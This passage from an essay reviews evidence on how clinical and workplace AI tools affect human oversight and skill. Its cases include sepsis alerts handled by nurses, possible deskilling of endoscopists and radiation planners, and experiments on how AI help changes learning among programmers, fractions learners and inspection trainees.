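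Ethnography can show that the nurses did work nobody had planned, what it consisted of and why doctors welcomed or resented it. Finding out whether fewer patients died as a result requires a comparison with similar patients treated without the system. Ethnography also cannot separate the model's contribution from the nurses'. Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether regular phone calls about sepsis had helped simply by keeping it in doctors' minds. One emergency doctor described becoming more vigilant while imagining the Sepsis Watch staff looking down from upstairs. Even the planned before-and-after study could not test whether the calls helped simply as reminders, which would require comparing calls based on the model with calls based on a simpler checklist.

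Results from another sepsis model suggest that the nurse's message matters. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared patients in two emergency departments before and after they began using the model. The share of sepsis patients who died in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, and completion of the bundle rose by 5 points. Nurses reported telling a doctor or other clinician about their concern in about 55 per cent of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. But nurses may have been more likely to speak up about patients who looked very ill, whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway. As in Allegheny County, other changes during the study could account for some of the improvement.

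### Alerts as extra work

At Duke, two nurses helped design the system and had a say in how the calls worked. Nurses elsewhere have often had less influence. Scientific American's 2026 article *AI enters the exam room* describes BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis Health tried on its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a representative of the California Nurses Association, requested a formal discussion before the launch, as the union's contract allowed, but got few clear answers. The alerts showed that vital signs had changed but not what was wrong, and Beebe often found nothing when she followed them up. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because it had no clear advantage over existing monitors.

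Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. If so, they were more reliable than Duke's red cards. But Mitchell complained that hospital policy made staff assess every alert, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. The burden of false alarms therefore depends on how much work the rules require for each one, as well as on how often they happen.

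Checking can also reduce the time a tool is supposed to save. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent phones heart patients before a procedure, and the unit's director credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse at the hospital, told the city council that nurses still have to check its work. Unless the time spent checking was already subtracted from the 200 hours, the true saving is smaller.

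*AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute (Wells and Park, 2026), combines real nurses' experiences into a fictional night shift. The nurse checks AI-written chart summaries for errors and has spent the week looking, without success, for someone who can override the AI's work schedule. A composite can show what kinds of work these tools create, but not how common that work is. Professional bodies have started asking for a role in the decisions that create this work. Brad Goettl, the chief nursing officer of American Nurses Enterprise, wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI (Hagland, 2026).

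### Checking without the authority to act

Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have both knowledge and power, but at Duke these belonged to two different people. The nurse saw the score and studied the chart, while the doctor made the decision. Under the original rules, a nurse who thought the model was right could not start antibiotics, and one who thought it was wrong had to phone the doctor before taking the patient off the list.

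Nurses mostly accepted this. One told Sandhu and colleagues that if a doctor wasn't worried about sepsis, the nurse would not argue, because the doctor had seen the patient and the nurse had only seen a screen. This was often sensible, given how many red cards were false alarms, but it also meant that a correct warning could stop with one busy doctor. Another nurse said it would be hard to press doctors for antibiotics if they did not know the nurses or understand their role.

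The person without authority may also be the one who notices that an alert has led to the wrong treatment. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman who arrived in the emergency department with very low blood pressure and triggered a sepsis alert. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to give her intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing and that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead. If Hart's account is accurate, the patient's safety depended on a nurse refusing an instruction and a doctor happening to overhear. The hospital would not comment on the case.

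One response is to have the alert call the rapid response team automatically, so that nobody has to persuade a colleague that the patient deserves a visit. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an AI system that did this. Fewer inpatients died, but the team had more call-outs. The finding is only an association, so the automatic calls may not have caused the fall in deaths.

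A hospital that keeps a nurse between the model and the doctor could instead give the nurse limited powers, such as clearing obvious false alarms, ordering blood tests under an agreed protocol, or calling a second senior doctor when the first declines. It could also tell the nurse and the doctor what happened to the patient afterwards. Several of Duke's emergency doctors asked for feedback on cases that they had missed and the system had detected. Nurses need the same feedback on warnings they did not pursue, because without it they cannot learn when they should have argued.

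## Endoscopists and cancer specialists: what happens to experts' skills

The nurses who ran Sepsis Watch gained a skill because the system gave them a new task, but other specialists have seen software take over part of a task they spent years learning. Two recent studies of medical experts looked for the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted in such cases. In Poland, researchers compared how often doctors working without AI found precancerous growths before and after their clinics introduced it. In North America, researchers spent a year watching cancer specialists work with new planning software and asking how their judgement was changing.

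### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large bowel and inspects the lining on the way out. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software analyses the video as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

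Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed such software in late 2021 for a randomised trial, after which it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before installation with examinations on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after installation, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

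Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The rate fell at all four centres. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than one in 100 such comparisons.

Even with the software on, the detection rate after installation was only 25.3 per cent. In a trial covering only those months, AI would appear to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, although both figures were lower than the rate before AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a combined analysis of 44 such trials, in which the rate was 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. But Zhou points out that the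 argument applies only if the doctors working without AI in those trials had used it before.

### Other explanations for the fall

Once the centres had installed AI, a random schedule decided which patients had it, but patients were not randomly assigned to come before or after the installation. Other changes around the end of 2021 could therefore explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations that qualified for the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas.

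The patients examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. Adjustment cannot account for unrecorded differences, though, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. As Zhou notes, the study also had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Doctors who withdraw it too quickly will probably miss more, whether or not they have used AI.

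The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since a clinic that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three even if nothing has changed. Figures for individual doctors are even less reliable, because each doctor contributed an average of only about 42 examinations before the change and 34 after it. With so few, chance alone can move a doctor's rate by as much as 20 percentage points.

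*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports another objection, that two other measures did not fall significantly. The objection is weak for the first measure, the average number of adenomas per examination. That number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and missed statistical significance only because it varies more between patients. The second measure, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, so any loss may have been confined to less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a change of nearly half in either direction.

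The fall in detection is probably real, but it is much less certain that AI caused it. Budzyń's team accepted this in a reply to letters about the study, saying their work generated a hypothesis for proper trials to test. Sánchez searched for direct evidence that AI had reduced clinicians' skills and found only this study.

### Lost skill or a change of habit

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, especially while still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. They may have searched less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used detection software. If doctors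 get used to waiting for the software to display a box, they may keep waiting when it is off. The difference matters because a habit might disappear soon after doctors stop using the software, whereas a lost skill needs retraining.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably spots growths, doctors get less practice at spotting them but can pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. Reallocation may well happen, but the Polish figures show no benefit from it, because doctors found no more adenomas with AI than they had before its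 introduction.

Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, also found no benefit when Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit tried detection software for three months. The 24 endoscopists found adenomas in 41.8 per cent of 619 examinations before the trial and 40.1 per cent of 619 during it. The researchers did not assign patients at random, but they compared the change with that at five other units without the software and still found no clear effect. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a similar result from a small randomised trial of 497 patients in Europe and Canada, with detection rates of 38.4 per cent with AI and 37.7 per cent without it.

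Ladabaum and colleagues' most worrying explanation is that the software found extra growths, but doctors unconsciously exposed the lining less thoroughly because they felt protected by the software. The software can only detect what the camera shows. If this explanation is right, AI can make experts less careful even while it helps them, and the two effects can cancel out.

Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, put this and other explanations to the Stanford endoscopists. The only explanation most of them accepted was that the software might not have found many extra growths, though the doctors with the highest detection rates were more likely than the others to believe that it had made people relax. Large majorities were enthusiastic about AI both before and after they tried it, so distrust does not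 explain the trial's negative result. Before they learned the results, 38 per cent believed that the software had improved their detection, which shows that doctors' own impressions are a poor guide to whether AI is helping them.

The best evidence on whether unaided performance recovers comes from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth 5 millimetres or larger. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000.

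| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, veterans | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |
| Ladabaum and colleagues, all doctors | 41.8% | 40.1% | not measured |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. They suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still switching between working with and without AI, and that the effect fades once doctors stop using AI. This fits the idea that the Polish doctors had changed their habits rather than lost their skills.

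The Norwegian study does not rule out a lasting loss, however. Its margin of error includes a fall of up to about five percentage points among the experienced doctors. These doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors clearly benefited from AI, but they were still gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

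### What pilots keep and lose

Skills may also fade at different rates. According to Margondai and colleagues, a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found that pilots used to automation had largely kept their ability to fly by hand, but were worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more. But in the reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Budzyń's team cite a 2016 study as evidence that heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

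If Casner's pattern holds in medicine, a doctor who can still steer the camera well may be less likely to notice a flat growth at the edge of the picture. This would seriously weaken human oversight, which depends more on noticing and diagnosing problems than on manual skill. An employer who tested only whether staff could still carry out the procedure would not detect this decline.

### A year with radiation planners

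The software that cancer specialists use to plan radiation treatment drafts the whole plan, whereas detection software only marks what it finds. Each patient needs a plan that gives the tumour a high dose while sparing the healthy organs around it. A doctor called a radiation oncologist directs the treatment, a dosimetrist works out the plan, and a medical physicist fine-tunes the machines. Mistakes can be serious because nobody can undo a dose of radiation.

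Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed a five-site hospital system through its first year of using commercial planning software they call RadPlan. The study involved 42 professionals: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked. In the workshops, participants drew stick-figure comics about their relationship with the software. Many staff saw AI as an invader and the researchers as its representatives, so the team first spent months helping with AI projects to earn their trust.

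RadPlan was a success by the hospital's usual measures, with planning 15 per cent faster and the plans slightly better. Ehsan and colleagues argue that these gains hid a gradual loss of expertise, which they divide into three stages.

They call the first stage "asymptomatic effects", meaning changes in behaviour that do not show up in performance figures. One dosimetrist had usually drafted three or four candidate plans by hand, but now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's suggestion. A physicist noticed that the software's plans had all begun to look right, even when they weren't perfect. A senior oncologist, who used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, said, "My intuition is rusting." An administrator reasonably asked what the problem was, since the quality of the plans had stayed within acceptable limits.

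Staff trusted RadPlan with routine tumours but were more careful with unusual ones. One senior oncologist ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even in complex cases.

The second stage, which Ehsan and colleagues call "chronic harms", appeared about six months after the software arrived. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists in the study said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand than a year earlier. One said it would be hard to keep up with the caseload if the hospital took RadPlan away. Some people also lost confidence. A physicist described always checking the AI's answer and sometimes doubting their own, even when they disagreed with the AI.

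The third stage is "identity commoditization", the fear or reality of becoming an interchangeable supervisor of a machine. Staff worried about turning into "AI babysitters" and "button-pushers", and some thought managers would come to see them as an unnecessary expense. Managers had not downgraded anyone's job during the study, so this is evidence of anxiety, which people can feel without losing skill. At Stanford, 21 of 22 endoscopists said their ability was a critical part of their professional identity, but only two worried that technology would replace them in important parts of their work. RadPlan may have caused more worry partly because it takes over more of the job than detection software does.

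Doing less by hand is not always a loss, either. If RadPlan's first plan is good, drafting three more may waste time. But the dosimetrist's old routine also gave her alternatives to compare with the software's plan and kept her in practice for days when the software failed. The hospital's figures did not capture these benefits, and nobody measured how much they were worth, so it is unclear whether she could safely give up the routine.

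### Showing colleagues' decisions

After a few months, when staff had begun to voice concern, the researchers added a display to RadPlan next to the AI's predicted doses. It showed who had made earlier decisions, what they had decided, when and why. Ehsan and colleagues call this social transparency. For example, a patient from abroad might need a different treatment because of a visa, which RadPlan does not take into account. A clinician who sees how colleagues dealt with a similar case can recognise that the software's plan may not be suitable.

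This display showed what colleagues knew that the software didn't, unlike an explanation from the AI. Participants said that seeing colleagues overrule RadPlan reminded them to question it and helped them maintain their own skills. To stop managers from using the records to monitor staff, the researchers showed them only to clinicians, let people hide their names and kept the data separate from performance measures.

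The display may have helped, but the study cannot show how much because everyone had access to it, leaving no comparison group. Staff were already reviewing its records in the third workshop, at six months, but the dosimetrists still reported slower manual work at nine months, so at best the display slowed the loss. It could also encourage people to copy each other, though participants thought their habit of challenging colleagues would prevent this.

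### How staff kept in practice

A minority of staff found their own ways to maintain their skills. One made at least one plan a week without AI and called it "sharpening the blade". A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee from the others. Another participant treated three instant approvals in a row as a signal to review a case without AI. Some of the Stanford endoscopists also enjoyed trying to spot growths before the software flagged them.

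Like one of the designs Buçinca tested, the bet makes people answer before they see the AI's answer. They then see at once how the two compare. But the winner is whoever best predicts RadPlan, who may not be the best planner. A player could do very well by learning the software's mistakes. The weekly plan without AI avoids this problem and exercises the whole skill, though it takes longer and gives no feedback unless a colleague reviews the result.

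These habits depended on a few enthusiasts, and most staff became complacent. When someone at a workshop argued for regular practice by hand, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

### A framework for protecting skill

Ehsan and colleagues worked with the staff to turn such habits into a framework. It aims for what they call sociotechnical immunity, the capacity to notice a loss of skill early, stop it from spreading and recover from it. For example, the software could flag a borderline plan that someone has approved instantly, and a colleague would then review the plan without AI and record the reasons for any change. The team would also practise planning by hand every month.

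The framework is mainly a set of questions. Workers ask which parts of their job make it meaningful and which of their skills are fading. Designers ask how the software can show its uncertainty and which tedious tasks it should take over first. Managers ask which tasks should stay with people, how much of the time saved should go to practice or teaching, and how staff can override the software without being punished. This last question resembles Sterz and colleagues' concern with causal power and fitting intentions, but the framework adds that an overseer's knowledge has to be maintained.

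The staff also wanted the framework to protect their jobs. They expected managers to resist open opposition to AI, so they presented manual practice as quality control. One oncologist recorded a weekly manual session as "quality assurance for AI validation". Another said that the display's records had revealed 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed in a month, and the team used such records to prevent a staff cut. These records give the hospital useful information about RadPlan's weaknesses. But staff who are trying to show that they are needed have more reason to record the software's failures than its successes, so the records are not a fair measure of its reliability.

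To test the framework, the researchers held a workshop with seven healthcare professionals who were new to the study and another with ten people from software engineering. Each group made up a scenario and worked through it with the framework. In the software group's scenario, an AI wrote tax code that passed its tests but rounded pennies the wrong way. A junior engineer accepted it without review, and a senior colleague found the mistake late. The group proposed flagging AI-written code that nobody had edited and having two people review it without AI. They also wanted to keep important financial code for humans and hold monthly exercises in coding by hand.

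Participants said the framework gave them words for worries they had found hard to explain to managers. They also feared that the exercises would become an empty ritual unless they were part of normal work. People in two professions found the framework useful to discuss, but nobody put the proposals into practice and measured whether they preserved anyone's skill.

### How far to trust the specialists' accounts

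Ehsan and colleagues saw changes that the Polish records could not show, such as a dosimetrist drafting fewer plans. They have much weaker evidence that anyone's ability declined. At one workshop, they asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to make a plan without AI. The dosimetrists took longer than they used to, but the researchers give no times and mention no earlier test for comparison. The dosimetrists may also have been slower because they were planning in front of colleagues and researchers.

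Most of the other evidence is self-reported. People can lose skill without noticing, and workshops about fading skills may encourage them to perceive a loss that isn't there, so the true loss could be larger or smaller than they reported. Some quotations carry participant codes that do not match the list of participants, so the speaker's profession is not always clear.

All the staff worked for one hospital system and used the same software. The study had no comparison group without the software, so even a measured decline might have had another cause, such as a heavier caseload. The study gives good evidence that planners practised less and worried about their skills, but only weak evidence of how much skill they lost.

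### A study that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. This design suits measuring temporary changes in attention but is less suited to measuring lasting loss of skill, because a doctor who loses skill in the first period will carry the loss into the second.

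To detect a lasting loss of skill, researchers could randomly assign doctors to three groups for a year or more. One group would work without AI, another would use it for every case, and a third would use it but also practise regularly without it. All the doctors would take the same kind of unaided test before the study and every few months during it, using recorded examinations with known answers. At the end, the researchers would take the AI away from everyone for several months to see whether performance recovered by itself and whether the doctors who had practised had lost less.

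The researchers would also need to record detection rates and withdrawal times on ordinary days without AI, because people try harder when they know they are being tested. If detection fell on those days but test scores held steady, the doctors would still have the skill but would not be using it fully. If test scores fell too, the doctors would have lost some of the skill.

Such a study would need roughly 820 ordinary examinations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and more to allow for differences between doctors. Leaving some doctors without AI could be justified because studies of ordinary practice have often found no benefit from it, and Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline made no recommendation on using the software.

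A version for radiation planning could give dosimetrists comparable old cases at each test, time them, and compare the doses their plans would deliver to the tumour and the healthy organs. It should also include AI plans with planted faults. A dosimetrist who has become slower at drafting plans may still be good at spotting bad ones, which matters more for someone who oversees RadPlan.

Hospitals can act before these results are available. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that they track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Such practice can harm real patients if the doctor misses something the AI would have found. Doctors could use recordings instead, but they would not learn how to move the camera to see behind a fold in the bowel. For that they would need a simulator, or a second doctor who watches the AI's output and points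 out anything they missed before the examination ends.

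## Learners: what AI help does to the acquisition of a skill

A veteran endoscopist who gets careless while using detection software may recover by switching it off, but a newcomer who has always used it has no earlier skill to recover. The newcomer's lack of skill may also go unnoticed, because there is no earlier performance to compare with. The useful comparison is with people who learned the same job without AI, who may soon be hard to find in some workplaces.

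Newcomers also depend on routine work, since junior staff have traditionally learned by doing simple tasks that somebody needed done anyway. If a machine takes over these tasks, junior staff lose that practice, even though the employer loses nothing immediately. Bainbridge feared that the next generation of plant operators would lose practice in the same way.

### Trainee surgeons and the robot

Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw practice disappear this way in operating theatres. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane spent two years at five sites comparing how trainee surgeons, called residents, learned open surgery and robotic surgery. A separate set of interviews covered 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

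In open surgery, residents learn by taking on more and more of the operation. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control the instruments from a console, so the surgeon no longer needs a resident's help. Residents therefore got much less practice. The practice they did get was also worse, Beane explained in Medical Xpress (2018), because surgeons constantly corrected them in front of others and kept taking back control. One resident described being "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap". In open surgery, residents usually carry on working after a mistake.

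Beane told UC Santa Barbara that surgical residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" with robots. This estimate doesn't measure how well they later operate.

A few residents did learn robotic surgery well, often by bending the rules. Some worked under star surgeons who ran several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). Others moved to hospitals with little experience of robots, where they seemed competent by comparison and surgeons were under less pressure to finish quickly. These residents were often nervous, but Beane believes they learned because they had to struggle. They may also have been unusually able or determined to begin with.

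The robot was not an AI, but the same thing can happen wherever a machine lets an expert work without an assistant. In an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, Beane reports that researchers have seen similar obstacles to learning in start-ups, policing, investment banking and online education.

### Programmers learning a new library

Beane's residents mostly watched, but other learners do the task themselves with an AI that can do it for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how this affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

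Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood Trio's main ideas and could read and find errors in code that used it.

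The group with AI scored on average 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference that chance alone would produce about once in 100 experiments. The paper gives the gap as 17 per cent, though 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15 per cent. AI did not clearly save time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

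The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. While doing the tasks, the typical participant without AI ran into three errors, and the typical participant with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned from fixing these errors themselves. If so, participants with AI got less practice in the skill that people most need when they check AI-written code.

Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Experience did not remove the gap, which suggests that even skilled programmers are beginners with an unfamiliar tool. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the results don't show whether the gap would last. They also had little reason to learn Trio, because they were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible. Someone who needed the library for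 their job might use AI more carefully, though perhaps not under a deadline.

### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

Scores varied widely within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
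| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who used AI to understand the code did much better than those who used it only to get the code working. Effort alone doesn't explain the difference, because people who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, and those who kept asking for fixes took the longest and learned the least.

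But participants chose how to use the AI, so the table does not show that copying the high scorers would help. Someone who asks how Trio works may already understand more than someone who keeps pasting in error messages. The groups are also very small, and the highest average comes from two people. Data from outside the laboratory have a similar weakness. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that groups of users differed in how they practised, in a way consistent with AI use, but could not establish that AI caused the difference.

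To find out whether the way people use AI matters, researchers have to change it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 704 UK adults who were practising fractions. Participants did ten practice problems and then six new ones without AI. One group practised without AI, and the other four practised with an assistant that gave hints by default and complete answers only on request.

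One of these four groups received feedback after every problem. The feedback described how the person had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their understanding. It did not tell them to use the assistant less. Another group earned points for working independently. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 for the whole answer. A third group had both the feedback and the points, and the fourth had only the assistant.

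| Practice condition | Problems where people asked for the whole answer | Correct on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | not applicable | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

The two groups with feedback got about 66 per cent of the test right, compared with 60 per cent for the two groups that had the assistant without feedback, a difference of about a third of a question on a six-question test. Feedback brought people roughly level with those who had practised without AI, but not clearly above them. The evidence for the improvement is modest, because Maier and colleagues had decided in advance to test only for a benefit, and a test that also allowed for harm would have narrowly missed the usual standard of significance.

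Feedback made people less likely to keep asking for whole answers, though it did not stop them from asking for a first one. After taking a whole answer, people with feedback took the next one 56 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for people without it. The points were less useful. They made people use the assistant less, but people still asked for the whole answer on most of the problems where they used it, and they did no better on the test. An employer who simply rewards trainees for using less AI might get the same result.

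Access to the assistant did not clearly lower test scores, unlike in the Trio experiment. This may be because people had to ask for a whole answer, and fewer than 40 per cent of those with only the assistant ever did. In an earlier fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, AI harmed later performance, and 61 per cent of participants said they had used it mainly to get answers.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with cheap AI help, expensive AI help or none, and then alone again. Those offered cheap help asked for it more often. Their unaided score, measured as a rate of reward, rose by 1.32, compared with 1.66 for those offered expensive help and 1.95 for those offered none. This order is what one would expect if help replaces practice, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one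 between cheap help and no help about one time in ten.

### When AI help improves unaided performance

Learners have often done better with software designed to teach than with software designed to finish the task. Maier and colleagues cite research in which AI tutors that followed good teaching practice outperformed active-learning classes, where students work on problems instead of only listening. In another study they cite, students learned about as much from AI-written maths hints as from human tutors' hints.

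These results do not contradict the Trio experiment, because their comparison groups differed. An AI tutor can respond to each student at once, while a teacher has to divide their attention among a class. In the Trio experiment, most of the programmers without AI could finish the tasks by themselves with the instructions and a web search. AI is probably most useful to learners who would otherwise be stuck or badly taught.

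The same model can also help or harm depending on its instructions. Maier's team describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised maths with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse in a later exam without it. They did not realise they had learned less. A version that guided students instead of giving them solutions prevented this loss. However, withholding answers can discourage weaker students, and people can get round the restriction if an ordinary chatbot is available.

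Seeing a finished answer can sometimes help people learn, though. In experiments on writing job-application letters, people who practised with an AI tool worked less and learned more than those who practised without it. People who saw a letter the tool had improved, without practising further, gained as much as those who had practised with the tool. A good letter may be easy to learn from because its strengths are visible. The answer to a fractions problem, by contrast, shows almost nothing about how to reach it. The two programmers who had AI write the code and then questioned it may have turned a finished answer into a useful example.

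A combined analysis of coding studies, also cited by Maier and colleagues, found that generative AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on learning. In an average like this, large positive and negative effects can cancel out, so an employer can't tell from it whether a particular tool will help a particular trainee.

### Learning the machine's mistakes

People who learn from an AI's examples can also learn its errors. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. Half the students saw an AI's diagnosis with each of the first 60 images. The AI was right about 50 of them but always wrong about one type, in which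 40 per cent of the cells were dark and 60 per cent light.

All the students then classified 25 new images without AI. Those who had seen the AI's advice misclassified 26 per cent of the images of this type, compared with 1 per cent for the other students. They also carried the error over to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In 76 per cent of cases they gave these images the diagnosis that matched the AI's mistake, compared with 39 per cent for the others. On the remaining images they did slightly better than students who had never had AI, so they had also learned something useful.

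This is worrying for oversight, because people trained this way would be worst at catching the mistakes their own AI tends to make. Baum and Laux feared a similar loss of independent judgement in doctors. The students knew the correct rule and could apply it easily, yet many still followed the AI. Nobody told them which of their answers were right, though, and such feedback might have broken the habit.

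A factory experiment in *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, 2024) had a more encouraging result. The researchers trained students to inspect snowshoes at the end of an assembly line. Each student checked 30 snowshoes, six of them faulty. One group trained without AI. A second used a fully automated system that decided whether each snowshoe was faulty and was always right. A third used a partially automated system that suggested an answer but left the decision to the student, and that missed one of the six faults. All the students then inspected another 30 snowshoes without AI.

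Students who had trained with full automation were worse at finding faults than those who had trained with partial automation. The partial-automation group did about as well as students who had trained without AI. They also felt more in control than the full-automation group and found the training more meaningful.

The statistics imply that only about 33 of the 100 students in the analysis took this test without AI, or about 11 from each kind of training. The two AI systems differed in accuracy as well as in who made the decision. Students with partial automation knew their system was right only 83 per cent of the time, so they had a reason to keep looking. The experiment cannot show whether they learned more because they made the decisions or because they could not rely on the machine.

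The AI in the medical experiment was also right 83 per cent of the time and left the decision to the student, yet those students learned to make its errors. This may be because they knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, and its mistakes followed a consistent pattern that they could learn. The snowshoe inspectors, by contrast, had seen all six possible faults beforehand and knew how often the AI was right.

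The medical students who made these errors most often also tended to rate the AI as more helpful and accurate. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, found a related pattern among knowledge workers. The 319 participants gave 936 examples of how they used generative AI in their jobs. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Some said they lacked time to check the output or did not know the subject well enough to improve it.

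New staff often lack both confidence and knowledge, so they may be the least likely to question an AI. In the fractions experiment, too, less confident people asked for whole answers more often. However, the survey relied on people describing their own thinking, and it cannot show that AI made anyone worse at thinking. Thinking less about a routine email may also be sensible.

### Training people to oversee AI

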